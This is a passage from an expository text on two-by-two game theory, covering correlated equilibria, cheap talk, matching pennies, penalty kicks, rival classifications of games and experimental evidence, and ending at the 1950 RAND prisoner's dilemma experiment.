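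A leader or hero helps both players, but if both players in either game try to be one, each gets a payoff of 1. Some writers use "battle of the sexes" as another name for Leader, but the story fits Hero, because most people who end up apart from their partner would rather be at their own favorite event.

### Shared signals

If the man and the woman can both see the same coin toss, they can agree to go to the fight on heads and to the ballet on tails. Once the coin has landed, neither gains by going elsewhere. Both have the same expected payoff, 1.5, which is more than twice what the mixed equilibrium gives.

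Aumann generalized this idea in 1974. In a **correlated equilibrium**, a random device recommends a choice to each player, and each does best to follow the recommendation if the other does too. The players need not see each other's recommendations. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which one player's recommendation contains no information about the other's.

A public coin works less well in Chicken. If the drivers toss a coin to decide who swerves, each expects (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5, slightly less than the 4.67 of the mixed equilibrium, because they never reach the cell where both swerve. Private recommendations do better. Suppose someone draws one of three cards at random. On one card both drivers swerve, and on each of the other two a different driver swerves while the other goes straight. Each driver learns only her own move.

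- A driver told to go straight knows that the other will swerve. She gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying.
- A driver told to swerve thinks it equally likely that the other will swerve or go straight. She expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by obeying and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by disobeying.

Both drivers obey, they never crash, and each expects a payoff of (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5. Making the card on which both swerve twice as likely as either of the others raises this to 5.25. If that card were any more likely, a driver told to swerve would go straight instead, because the other driver would be likely enough to swerve. So no device can give each driver the 6 they would get if both always swerved.

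Two animals that both notice which of them was on the territory first are using that fact as a signal, just as players can use a coin toss. In each case, the players must also expect each other to follow the signal. If everyone else ignores it, a player gains nothing by following it.

### One message or two

Players who can talk have less need to coordinate by tossing a coin. As Charness notes, a message from one player should be enough to coordinate them in the battle of the sexes, and the outcome then depends on who gets to send it. The sender announces her favorite equilibrium, and the other player does best to go along with it.

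Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1989), in *Communication in the Battle of the Sexes Game*, tested this with players who met only once. In some games neither player could communicate, in some one player announced a choice in advance, and in others both announced choices at the same time, either once or in three successive rounds. Players coordinated best when only one of them sent messages. There was more conflict when both did, though one round of messages still helped and three rounds helped more.

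In the same researchers' 1992 experiment, where one equilibrium was better for both players, two messages worked better than one. A player who needs reassurance gets more of it when both speak. In the battle of the sexes, each player knows which equilibrium the other prefers, and two announcements usually just repeat the disagreement.

A model by Joseph Farrell, which Crawford describes, explains why further rounds of talk help. In each round, both players announce a choice. As soon as their announcements form an equilibrium, they play it, and if this never happens they play the mixed equilibrium. With payoffs of 2 and 1 and a single round, each player announces their own favorite four times out of five, and the announcements form an equilibrium 32% of the time. This raises each player's expected payoff from 0.67 without talk to 0.93. Three rounds bring it almost to 1, but no number of rounds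 brings it above 1, while tossing a coin to choose between the two equilibria gives 1.5. More talk makes each player more willing to hold out for the equilibrium they prefer, which removes much of the benefit.

Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, studied a harder version of the game in which each player had private information about their own preferences. About 80% of players reported their preferences truthfully, whether one player or both sent messages, but payoffs were again higher when only one did.

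Talk should achieve less in Chicken than in the battle of the sexes, because Aumann's argument about promises in the stag hunt applies to Chicken too. Row wants Column to swerve whatever Row plans to do, so she would announce "straight" either way. A driver who wants the other to swerve needs a visible commitment, not just an announcement. In the battle of the sexes, a player who plans to give way wants the other to insist, so she has no reason to mislead.

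## Matching pennies: no stable pair of choices

A driver in Chicken can win by visibly throwing away her steering wheel, but in some other games, letting the opponent see your move first guarantees that you lose. The simplest of these is **matching pennies**. Two players each hide a coin under one hand, heads or tails up, and then uncover the coins together. Row wins Column's coin if the two match, and Column wins Row's if they differ.

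| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Suppose both show heads. Column does better by switching to tails, and Row then does better by switching to tails too. Column then wants to switch back to heads, and once Column does, Row wants to as well, which returns them to where they started. In every cell one of the players wants to move, so there is no pure equilibrium.

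The indifference method gives the mixed equilibrium. If Column shows heads with probability *q*, Row expects 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails, and these are equal when *q* = 1/2. By the same calculation with Column's payoffs, Row also shows heads half the time. A player who mixes evenly gets 0 on average whatever the other does, but any other mixture can lose. If Row shows heads 60% of the time and Column notices, Column can always show tails and win 0.2 per round on average. In 1928 von Neumann proved the **minimax theorem**, which states that in every two-player zero-sum game, the mixture with the best guaranteed average is also the equilibrium mixture.

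### The inspector and the taxpayer

Of the 144 strict games, 18 have this cycle. Matching pennies is not one of them, because its payoffs contain ties. The players rank the four outcomes in exactly opposite orders in only two of the 18, which are mirror images of each other. In the other 16, they agree on the order of at least one pair of outcomes.

For example, a tax inspector decides whether to check a return, and a taxpayer decides whether to cheat on it:

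| | Taxpayer is honest | Taxpayer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector checks** | −1, −1 | −2, −9 |
| **Inspector doesn't check** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |

Checking costs the inspector time, and an honest taxpayer finds it a nuisance. The inspector would rather not check an honest return, but if nobody checks, the taxpayer would rather cheat. The inspector would rather check a cheat, but if the inspector checks, the taxpayer would rather be honest. Both prefer the bottom left cell to either cell in the top row, so this is not a zero-sum game.

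If the inspector checks with probability *p*, the taxpayer expects −*p* from honesty and 2 − 11*p* from cheating, which are equal when *p* = 1/5. If the taxpayer cheats with probability *c*, the inspector expects −1 − *c* from checking and −5*c* from not checking, which are equal when *c* = 1/4.

Now suppose the government raises the fine, so that a cheat who is caught gets −19 instead of −9. The taxpayer is now indifferent when *p* = 1/10, so the inspector checks half as often. The taxpayer still cheats a quarter of the time, because that rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. To reduce cheating in this model, the government has to change the inspector's payoffs. If checking a return cost the inspector half a unit less, *c* would fall to 1/8.

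The result is less strange given how each side adjusts to the other. A heavier fine makes people more honest at first, but inspectors then find less cheating and check fewer returns, which makes cheating attractive again. This assumes that inspectors respond to how much cheating they find. If they always checked one return in five, the heavier fine would make everyone honest.

### Changing one payoff in the laboratory

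Real players may not follow this logic. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had 50 students at the University of Virginia play a version of matching pennies once. The payoffs were in cents:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 80, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Two other versions changed only Row's payoff for Top and Left, to 320 in one and 44 in the other. Column's payoffs stayed the same, so in equilibrium Row should choose Top half the time in all three versions.

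| Row's payoff for Top and Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The students in Row's position tended to choose Top, which had the large prize, and those in Column's position seem to have expected this. Each group's usual choice was the better one, given what the other did. When the prize was 320, Top was worth an average of 85 cents against the actual column players, and Bottom 74. Right was worth 78 cents to Column, and Left 42. Row would have been indifferent if Column had chosen Left one time in eight, but Column chose it slightly more often, which made Top the better choice.

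Attitudes to risk can't explain the result. Column gets either 40 or 80 in every cell, so even a very cautious Column is indifferent only if Row chooses Top half the time. Practice doesn't remove the effect either. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs in which row players still chose Top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds.

### Twelve games and four rival theories

Selten and Chmura (2008) tested the equilibrium over a longer period in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*. In Bonn, 864 students each played one cyclic game for 200 rounds against changing opponents, and learned the opponent's choice after every round. The 12 games formed six pairs. In one game of each pair, the two players' payoffs added up to the same total in every cell. The other game added a bonus to Row's payoff whenever Column chose Right, and to Column's payoff whenever Row chose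 Top. Like the fee that turned the prisoner's dilemma into Deadlock, the bonus changes neither the best responses nor the equilibrium.

| Top, equilibrium | Top, constant total | Top, with bonus | Left, equilibrium | Left, constant total | Left, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8% | 14% | 91% | 69% | 56% |
| 18% | 22% | 25% | 73% | 53% | 59% |
| 27% | 20% | 25% | 91% | 79% | 83% |
| 36% | 29% | 37% | 82% | 74% | 70% |
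| 36% | 33% | 33% | 73% | 66% | 65% |
| 45% | 45% | 44% | 64% | 60% | 60% |

Choices differed from the equilibrium by an average of 4 percentage points for Row and 13 for Column. In all 12 games, Column's choices were closer to an even split than they would have been in equilibrium.

Selten and Chmura compared the equilibrium with four other theories. One was **action-sampling equilibrium**, in which each player remembers seven of her opponents' past choices and picks the best response to them. In the first pair of games, Top is better for Row only if Column chooses Left more than ten times in eleven, so Row picks Top only if all seven choices she remembers were Left. Left is better for Column only if Row chooses Top less than one time in eleven, so Column picks Left only if none of the seven was Top. If Row chooses Top with probability *p* and Column chooses Left with probability *q*, then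 *p* = *q*⁷ and *q* = (1 − *p*)⁷. The solution is about 6% for Top and 66% for Left. In the game without the bonus, the students chose Top 8% of the time and Left 69% of the time, but in the game with the bonus they chose Left only 56% of the time.

The other three theories also replace perfect best responses with something cruder:

- In **payoff-sampling equilibrium**, a player compares what she earned in six past tries of each option.
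- In **quantal response equilibrium**, she usually picks the better option, and does so more reliably when the difference in payoff is larger.
- In **impulse balance equilibrium**, each round pulls her towards the option that would have paid more, in proportion to what she missed, with losses counting double. Her choices settle where the pulls in the two directions are equal.

In all four theories, a player's own payoffs can affect her choices. For example, in Goeree and Holt's game with the 320-cent prize, impulse balance predicts that Row will choose Top 73% of the time. They observed 96%, but impulse balance is meant for repeated play.

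Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first and Nash equilibrium last. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 X 2 Games: Comment*, found errors in Selten and Chmura's calculations. After correction, Nash equilibrium was still clearly the worst, but the other four concepts did about equally well. Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games: Reply*, accepted the corrections but disputed that the four did about equally well. In their tests, impulse balance did better than the two sampling theories in the games with a bonus and worse in the others, and quantal response never beat any of the three.

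### Penalty kicks

Students playing a game for the first time in a laboratory may not have enough time to learn it, but professional footballers have had years to learn penalty kicks. In a penalty kick, the ball reaches the goal line in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side before seeing where the ball is going. One player wants a goal and the other doesn't, so the game is zero-sum.

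Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 penalties from professional matches between 1995 and 2000, mostly in Spain, Italy and England. Kickers have a natural side, which is the goalkeeper's right for a right-footed player. The table gives the percentage of kicks that scored. (Only 7.5% of kicks went to the centre, and Palacios-Huerta counted these as natural because players told him they found the two equally easy.)

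| | Goalkeeper goes to the kicker's weaker side | Goalkeeper goes to the natural side |
|---|---|---|
| **Kicker shoots to the weaker side** | 58 | 95 |
| **Kicker shoots to the natural side** | 93 | 70 |

In equilibrium, kickers should shoot to their weaker side 38.5% of the time, and they did so 40.0% of the time. Goalkeepers should go to that side 42.0% of the time, and they did so 42.3%. The equilibrium also fits these choices better than at least one rival model from laboratory research, in which both players rely on samples of seven past choices. Under that model, kickers would shoot to the weaker side about 34% of the time and goalkeepers would go there about 44% of the time.

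Averages over many players could hide individual mistakes, so Palacios-Huerta also tested the 22 kickers and 20 goalkeepers who had each been involved in at least 30 penalties. In equilibrium, each player should do equally well on both sides. The difference between the sides was statistically significant at the 5% level for three of the 42 players, and chance alone would produce about two. The test is weak for any one player. For example, it found no significant difference for a kicker who scored 89% of the time on one side and 75% on the other over 42 kicks. But if many players had been choosing badly, more than three should have shown a significant difference.

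Pierre-André Chiappori, Steven Levitt and Tim Groseclose (2002) had data on fewer penalties, and most of their kickers took five or fewer, too few to test players individually. They instead worked out what equilibrium implies for totals across players who differ in skill. According to Palacios-Huerta, their data supported these predictions, and so did his own. *Do soccer players play the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium?* compared several ways of predicting kicks and dives in top leagues and tournaments. The equilibrium predictions were the most accurate, even though some of the other methods used information about how often players chose each direction.

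Experience with penalties may help in other settings. Professional players came very close to equilibrium in a laboratory game with the same structure as a penalty (Palacios-Huerta and Volij 2008, *Experientia Docet*), though economists have since disputed how well such skills carry over to the laboratory. In a field experiment, junior players took penalties against the same opponents repeatedly, and the results were broadly consistent with the theory (Sentana 2025, *Testing mixed strategies in the field*). So the equilibrium describes experienced players much better than it describes newcomers, even newcomers with 200 rounds of practice.

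### Being predictable

Players must choose each side with the right frequency and in an unpredictable order. A kicker who alternated between left and right would have the right frequencies, but any goalkeeper who noticed would know where the next ball was going. Goalkeepers do look for patterns, and some professionals have kept written records on their opponents. Most people switch too often when they try to be random. Walker and Wooders found in 2001 that professional tennis players won equally often whichever side they served to, but changed sides too often. The footballers Palacios-Huerta studied avoided such patterns, and their choices didn't depend on their own previous kicks or dives, their opponents' choices or earlier results.

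The game between a kicker and a goalkeeper is zero-sum, so no outcome is Pareto-inferior and there is no social dilemma. Each player's problem is that the other may guess her choice.

In cyclic games that are not zero-sum, players may have a reason to cooperate. In Selten and Chmura's games with a bonus, Row could give Column the bonus by choosing Top, and Column could give Row the bonus by choosing Right. Students in an earlier pilot of such a game often reported trying to cooperate. In the main experiment, Row chose Top 3 to 8 percentage points more often with the bonus in four of the six pairs of games, and about equally often in the other two. How often Column chose Right did not change consistently.

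The inspector and the taxpayer also both do worse in equilibrium than they could. They get −1.25 and −0.2 on average, while an honest taxpayer and an inspector who doesn't check would both get 0. But this is not a prisoner's dilemma, because neither player has a dominant strategy, and the inspector can recover most of her loss alone. If she commits to checking 21% of returns and announces it, the taxpayer gets −0.21 on average from honesty and −0.31 from cheating. The taxpayer is therefore honest, and the inspector gets −0.21 instead of −1.25. The commitment must be binding, since she would rather stop checking once everyone is honest, and taxpayers must not find out which returns she will check.

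## Other ways to draw the class boundaries, and whether classes predict behaviour

Matching pennies, a tax inspection and a penalty kick have different payoffs, but in all three the best responses form a cycle. One could sort every two-by-two game by its best responses instead of by how the players rank the outcomes. Game theorists have proposed several alternatives to ranking, and these differ in which games they group with the prisoner's dilemma. The table compares them for the 12 symmetric games.

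| Games are in the same class if they have the same | Symmetric games classed with the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| Ranking of T, R, P and S | None |
| Best responses | Deadlock, Compromise, Concord, Harmony, Peace |
| Quarter of the T–S plane | None |
| Balance of shared interest and conflict | None, and the prisoner's dilemma itself splits into four classes |
| Sensitivity to how similar the players are | Stag hunt, Assurance, Chicken, Battle, Concord |

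### Fifteen classes of best responses

Against Left, Row can prefer Top, prefer Bottom or be indifferent, and likewise against Right, so she has 3 × 3 = 9 possible patterns of best responses. Column also has 9, which makes 81 combinations, but many differ only in the order of the rows or columns or in which player is called Row. Burnside's lemma, also used to count the 726 games with ties, gives (81 + 9 + 9 + 9 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 8 = 15 distinct combinations.

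The game theorist Peter Borm published these 15 classes in 1987. Marris and colleagues rediscovered them by a different argument and gave them names. Only four of the classes contain no ties, and they match the sorting of the strict games by dominance and number of equilibria:

| Class | What defines it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | Both players have a dominant strategy | Prisoner's dilemma, Deadlock, Harmony |
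| Samaritan | One player has a dominant strategy | Samaritan's dilemma, the one-sided dilemmas |
| Coordination | Two pure equilibria | Stag hunt, Chicken |
| Cycle | No pure equilibrium | The inspector and the taxpayer |

The stag hunt and Chicken belong in the same class because swapping the names of one player's strategies turns the equilibria of one game into those of the other.

In the other 11 classes at least one player is sometimes indifferent. A game with randomly drawn payoffs has no chance of belonging to most of them, but people do play games from these classes. Marris and colleagues describe one, which they call Daredevil, as an extreme case of Chicken. A driver who expects the other to go straight doesn't care whether she swerves. They believed that nobody had studied it. The contestants on "Golden Balls" were playing Daredevil, since their game had greed but no fear.

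The 15 classes don't distinguish the prisoner's dilemma from Deadlock. As the fee example showed, adding a constant to a player's payoffs whenever the other player makes a particular choice can turn either game into the other without changing any best response. If the difference between the two games is interesting, the classes can't capture every interesting strategic interaction in two-by-two games, as Marris and colleagues propose they do.

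Galam and Walliser (2010), in *Ising model versus normal form game*, compare two-by-two games with the Ising model, the standard model of a magnet in physics. The model consists of particles whose spins point up or down, and the energy of each depends on its own direction and on whether it agrees with its neighbors. Two spins can reproduce every pattern of equilibria that a two-by-two game can have, but they can't reproduce the prisoner's dilemma, because its equilibrium is also Pareto-inferior. To reproduce it, Galam and Walliser had to add an energy term that currently has no physical meaning.

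The same calculation works for payoffs. Write +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player gets

2.25 − 0.75 × (own choice) − 0.25 × (own choice) × (other's choice) + 1.75 × (other's choice).

If both cooperate, for example, a player's payoff is 2.25 − 0.75 − 0.25 + 1.75 = 3. The magnet lacks this last term. A player can't affect it, so it has no influence on her best response, but it measures how much the other's cooperation is worth to her. Mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection as long as the number in the last term exceeds 0.75. Charging each player 2.5 whenever the other cooperates lowers that number from 1.75 to 0.5, and the game becomes Deadlock.

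A scheme based on best responses therefore describes what selfish players will do, but not whether they will both regret the result. A dilemma depends on how each player ranks outcomes she can't choose between on her own, such as R and P, and best responses leave out those comparisons.

### Locating a game with two angles

Sorting games by best responses also ignores the size of the payoffs. Marris and colleagues keep some of that information by placing every game on a map, which reduces the eight numbers in its payoff table to two coordinates.

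In a symmetric game, greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are enough to find the equilibria. We can draw them as an arrow from the origin, with greed on the horizontal axis and fear on the vertical. Multiplying all the payoffs by 10 makes the arrow ten times longer but doesn't change its direction or the equilibria, so only the direction matters. In an asymmetric game each player has her own arrow, so two angles are enough to find the equilibria, provided neither player is always indifferent between her two strategies.

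| Game | T, R, P, S | Greed | Fear | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 27° |
| Deadlock, after a fee of 2.5 | 2.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 27° |
| The exchange of caps | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 45° |
| Aumann's stag hunt | 8, 9, 7, 0 | −1 | 7 | 98° |
| Chicken | 7, 6, 0, 2 | 1 | −2 | −63° |

Defecting is dominant between 0° and 90°. Above 90° greed disappears and the game has the equilibria of a stag hunt, and below 0° fear disappears and it has those of Chicken. Aumann's stag hunt is only 8° from the region where hunting rabbits is dominant, so a hunter has to be very sure that the other will hunt stag before she does so herself. The distance between two games is how far the players' arrows must turn to get from one to the other, and it is zero for the prisoner's dilemma and Deadlock in the table.

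Marris and colleagues measure their angles from the 45° line, so the exchange of caps, in which greed and fear are equal, is at the center of their map. They prove that this game and its relabeled versions are the only ones that added constants can turn both into a zero-sum game and into a game in which the players always get the same payoff as each other.

For example, if Bill and Rose each have to pay 3 whenever the other gives a cap away and 1 whenever the other keeps it, the payoffs become T = 1, R = 0, P = 0 and S = −1, and whatever one player gains the other loses. If each instead pays 4 whenever the other gives a cap away, the payoffs become T = 0, R = −1, P = 1 and S = 0. The two players' payoffs are then equal in each cell, and both do best when they both keep their caps. Both players keep their caps in all three games, but only in the original would both be better off exchanging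 them.

### The plane of T against S

Another map, the **T–S plane**, keeps the dilemma by fixing R above P and varying only T and S. Biologists and physicists often use it to study how cooperation evolves. Its two borders are T = R, where greed disappears, and S = P, where fear disappears.

| | T below R | T above R |
|---|---|---|
| **S above P** | Harmony | Chicken |
| **S below P** | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |

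Any symmetric game in which R and P differ has a place on this plane. "Cooperating" is the label for whichever choice is better for the players if they both make it, so R is higher than P. Subtracting P from every payoff and dividing by R − P then makes R equal to 1 and P equal to 0. If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, T becomes (5 − 1)/2 = 2 and S becomes (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5. Mengesha, Sun and Roy (2026), in *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms*, use this scaling to model how the game that a population thinks it is playing can change over time.

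The 12 symmetric rankings are divided unevenly among the quarters. Harmony's quarter has five, the stag hunt's has three (the stag hunt, Assurance and Coordination), Chicken's has three (Chicken, Battle and Hero), and the prisoner's dilemma is alone in its quarter. Deadlock is in Harmony's quarter, diagonally opposite the prisoner's dilemma, because its dominant strategy is also the choice that is better for both players if both make it.

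The four quarters combine the best-response patterns of symmetric games with a comparison of R and P. Adding that comparison is enough to separate the prisoner's dilemma from every other symmetric game.

### Shared interest and conflict

Marris and colleagues also mention a 2022 scheme that sorts symmetric games into 24 classes by splitting each game into two simpler games that add up to it. In the first, both players get the average of their two payoffs in each cell, so their interests are identical. In the second, each player gets half the difference between her payoff and the other's, so the game is zero-sum. For example, if only Row defects in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, her payoff of 5 is 2.5 from the first game plus 2.5 from the second, while Column's payoff of 0 is 2.5 from the first plus −2.5 from the second.

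The table gives what a player gains in each part by defecting instead of cooperating.

| Game | Shared part, other cooperates | Shared part, other defects | Conflict part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −0.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |
| Deadlock, after a fee of 2.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Aumann's stag hunt | −5 | 3 | 4 |
| Chicken | −1.5 | −4.5 | 2.5 |

Greed is the sum of the first and third numbers in a line, and fear is the sum of the second and third. In the prisoner's dilemma the shared interest always favours cooperating, but the conflict outweighs it whatever the other player does. In Chicken the conflict outweighs the shared interest only when the other player cooperates.

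Deadlock and the prisoner's dilemma have the same greed and fear, but the shared interest on balance favors cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and defecting in Deadlock. The two shared numbers add up to P − R, which is −2 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.5 in Deadlock.

Each of the two shared numbers can be positive or negative, and the three numbers can be ordered by size in six ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 classes. Four of them are prisoner's dilemmas, separated by the borders T + S = 2R, T + S = 2P and greed = fear. Some writers add conditions based on the first two borders to the definition of the game, but here those borders follow from the classification itself. These distinctions matter mainly in repeated play, since a selfish player who plays once defects in all four classes.

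### Adding what players believe about each other

The schemes so far use only the payoffs. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* adds beliefs about similarity to the extended version of Rapoport and Guyer's taxonomy to get 14 types of game. On the payoff side, it reduces the taxonomy's 11 categories to five groups: games where both players get their best payoff, games where a player is dissatisfied but can't do anything about it, games where a dissatisfied player can do something about it, games like the prisoner's dilemma, and games with no natural outcome.

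For symmetric games, the similarity threshold shows when beliefs about the other player matter. Suppose again that R is higher than P. If T is higher than S, the threshold is between 0 and 1, so a player who expects the other to choose as she does will cooperate, and one who expects the opposite will defect. If S is higher than T, cooperating gives her more on average however similar the other player is. Oye sorted games by the same two comparisons, R with P and T with S.

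Half of the 12 symmetric games are sensitive to similarity, which is useful to know when trying to change how a conflict turns out. Persuading two opponents that they think alike might lead them to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but it would have no effect in Deadlock. This reasoning assumes that people treat their own choice as evidence of the other player's, which causal decision theory rejects.

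### Do choices change at the borders?

If the classes predict behaviour, people should choose similarly in games of the same class and differently in games on opposite sides of a class boundary. Research on two-by-two games played once goes back at least to Guyer and Rapoport's *2 × 2 games played once* (1972). More recently, researchers have had the same people play games from several classes.

Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2016), in *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, recruited 541 people of different ages and backgrounds at a fair in Barcelona, who made 8,366 choices in total. R was always 10 and P always 5, while T could be any whole number from 5 to 15 and S any from 0 to 10, which makes 121 games. In each round, players got a random partner and a random game, and chose between two actions labelled with colors instead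 of "cooperate" and "defect". Points earned them tickets in a lottery for four shopping vouchers worth €50 each.

| Quarter | Equilibrium prediction | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0% | 29% |
| Chicken | 50% | 40% |
| Stag hunt | 50% | 46% |
| Harmony | 100% | 80% |

The predictions, averaged over the games in each quarter, put the two extremes in the right order. But people cooperated far more than predicted in the prisoner's dilemma and less than predicted in Harmony, where a selfish player has no reason to defect.

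Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues then described each person by four numbers, her cooperation rate in each quarter, and had a computer group people with similar numbers. It found five groups:

| Group | Share of people | When they cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Envious | 30% | If S is at least as high as T |
| Pessimists | 21% | If S is higher than P |
| Optimists | 20% | If R is higher than T |
| Trustful | 17% | Almost always |
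| Undefined | 12% | About half the time, in any game |

Optimists aim for the highest payoff in the table, and pessimists make the maximin choice, so optimists react to greed and ignore fear, while pessimists do the opposite. Their choices change exactly at the two borders between the quarters of the T–S plane. No group made the best selfish choice in all four quarters.

The envious switch from cooperating to defecting at a line that crosses the Harmony quarter. In the half where S is higher than T, the game is Harmony proper. In the other half it is Concord, where R > T > S > P. Cooperating is dominant in both games, but someone who cooperates alone in Concord gets less than the defector. The envious avoid this by defecting, even though it lowers their own payoff. The largest group in the experiment therefore treated the two games differently, although a scheme based on best responses puts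 them in the same class.

If everyone followed their group's rule, about 23% would cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, 44% in Chicken and 43% in the stag hunt, close to the observed rates. In Harmony's quarter, 94% would cooperate where S is at least T and 64% elsewhere. Some of this agreement is expected, because the computer formed the groups from the same four averages. It did not use the individual games, so the line at S = T that appeared when the researchers looked at those games is stronger evidence.

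The groups are less certain than the averages. Each person made about 15 choices, so each of their four numbers came from about four choices, and someone could easily look like an optimist by chance. Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues checked their groups and found them robust, so the groups are unlikely to be all noise, but many people may be in the wrong one.

### Changes within a class

The payoffs can matter a great deal without the game leaving its class. All four of the games that Charness and colleagues tested were prisoner's dilemmas. Rescaling them to R = 1 and P = 0 shows where they are on the T–S plane:

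| R in dollars | T, rescaled | S, rescaled | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.00 | −1.00 | 23% |
| 4 | 2.50 | −0.50 | 34% |
| 5 | 1.67 | −0.33 | 51% |
| 6 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 60% |

As R rises, the game approaches the border with the stag hunt, which it would reach at T = 1. Cooperation increased steadily as R rose, by 37 percentage points in total, but in Barcelona it differed by only 17 points between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

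The last two of these games are also in the part of the plane the Barcelona experiment covered, where only 29% cooperated on average. The Californian students played once for dollars, while the visitors to the fair played many rounds for lottery tickets, so results can differ more between two experiments than between two classes. Comparing classes is therefore safest within a single experiment.

### Thousands of games

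Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, ran the largest experiment of this kind. They generated 1,208 games with random payoffs from 1 to 50, using Robinson and Goforth's arrangement of the 144 strict games to cover the different types, and left out games without a pure equilibrium. Most types have a dominant strategy for at least one player, so they made more games of each type that doesn't. They made 22 games of each such type, compared with 8 if one player has a dominant strategy and 3 if both do. People could see each game from either player's seat, which made 2,416 versions. In December 2023, 4,673 Americans recruited online each played 20 of these, against a new opponent every time and without learning any results, for a total of 93,460 choices. Each participant received $2 plus a bonus of up to 50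 cents.

The researchers trained a neural network to predict, from the payoffs alone, what share of people would choose each option in a game. They then scored other theories on a scale from 0%, for guessing at random, to 100%, for predicting as well as the network.

| Theory | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Noisy, cautious players who think one step ahead | 82% |
| Players who think two steps ahead, with noise that depends on the game | 96% |
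| The same, with the number of steps also depending on the game | 97% |

The low score of the Nash equilibrium is evidence against the idea that classes determine behavior. When a game has a single pure equilibrium, the equilibrium prediction depends only on the best responses, so it stays the same throughout a class and changes abruptly at the border.

Players who think one step ahead assume that the other player chooses at random. They compare the average payoffs of their options and choose the better one more often when the difference is larger. In a symmetric game, ignoring caution about risk, the average payoff from cooperating minus that from defecting is (R + S − T − P)/2. Suppose R is 30, P is 10 and S is 5. Lowering T from 31 to 29 turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, but changes the difference only from −3 to −2, so hardly anyone would choose differently. Raising T from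 31 to 50 leaves the game a prisoner's dilemma, but changes the difference from −3 to −12.5.

The option such players prefer changes where greed and fear add up to zero. That line runs through the middle of Chicken's quarter and the stag hunt's, and in the stag hunt's it separates the games in which cooperating is risk-dominant from those in which it isn't. It touches the borders between the classes only at the corner where all four quarters meet.

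Zhu and colleagues found that the share of people choosing an option rose smoothly with its advantage in expected payoff, and rose more slowly in games that were harder to think about. They built an index of how complex a game is and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 other people. Players took longer over games with a higher index and were less sure they had chosen well, although both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

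Dominance still matters to some extent, because one component of the index is the number of steps of reasoning it takes to find the equilibrium. A player with a dominant strategy needs one step, and an opponent who has to predict that choice needs two. The other components, such as how widely the payoffs vary and how unequal they are, can change while the class stays the same.

The results from Barcelona and from Zhu's experiment are compatible. Zhu and colleagues predicted the share of people who chose each option, and that share can change smoothly even if each person switches abruptly, as long as people switch at different points. The Barcelona groups do switch at different points, but only at three lines, so the average would change in a few large steps. Zhu's smooth curves suggest that people's rules are more varied or less strict than the Barcelona groups' rules.

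Classes are better at predicting whether two players will reach an outcome that suits them. In *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory*, Zhong, Jacoby and colleagues (2025) had 310 people play eight games that varied in whether there was only one equilibrium, how large the total payoffs were, and whether the game treated both players equally. Pairs reached an outcome that paid something 89% to 95% of the time in the four games with a single equilibrium and 48% to 56% of the time in the other four. Larger total payoffs changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points.

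## How the prisoner's dilemma became the standard example

Only specialists have heard of most of the 78 strict games. But the prisoner's dilemma has attracted commentary in psychology, biology, politics, economics, law and philosophy, as Guerra-Pujol (2013) notes in *The Parable of the Prisoners*. It began in 1950 as an unnamed table of payoffs in pennies, and the story about prisoners came later.

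### A hundred rounds at RAND

After the Second World War, the RAND Corporation, a research organization, recruited mathematicians and other academics to study military strategy. Two of them, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, wanted to know whether people playing a non-zero-sum game without binding agreements would learn to reach a Nash equilibrium. According to *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (Roth, 1993), they expected their game to be a demanding test because both players earn much less at its equilibrium than by cooperating.

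In January 1950 two colleagues played it 100 times in a row. Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners Dilemma* (2008), drawing on a book by William Poundstone, identifies them as the economist Armen Alchian and John Williams, a mathematician. They communicated only by their choices. The payoffs for each round were in cents:

| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alchian cooperates** | 0.5, 1 | −1, 2 |
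| **Alchian defects** | 1, −1 | 0, 0.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with unequal payoffs, since Williams gets twice as much as Alchian if both cooperate. But each gains half a cent per round if they move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

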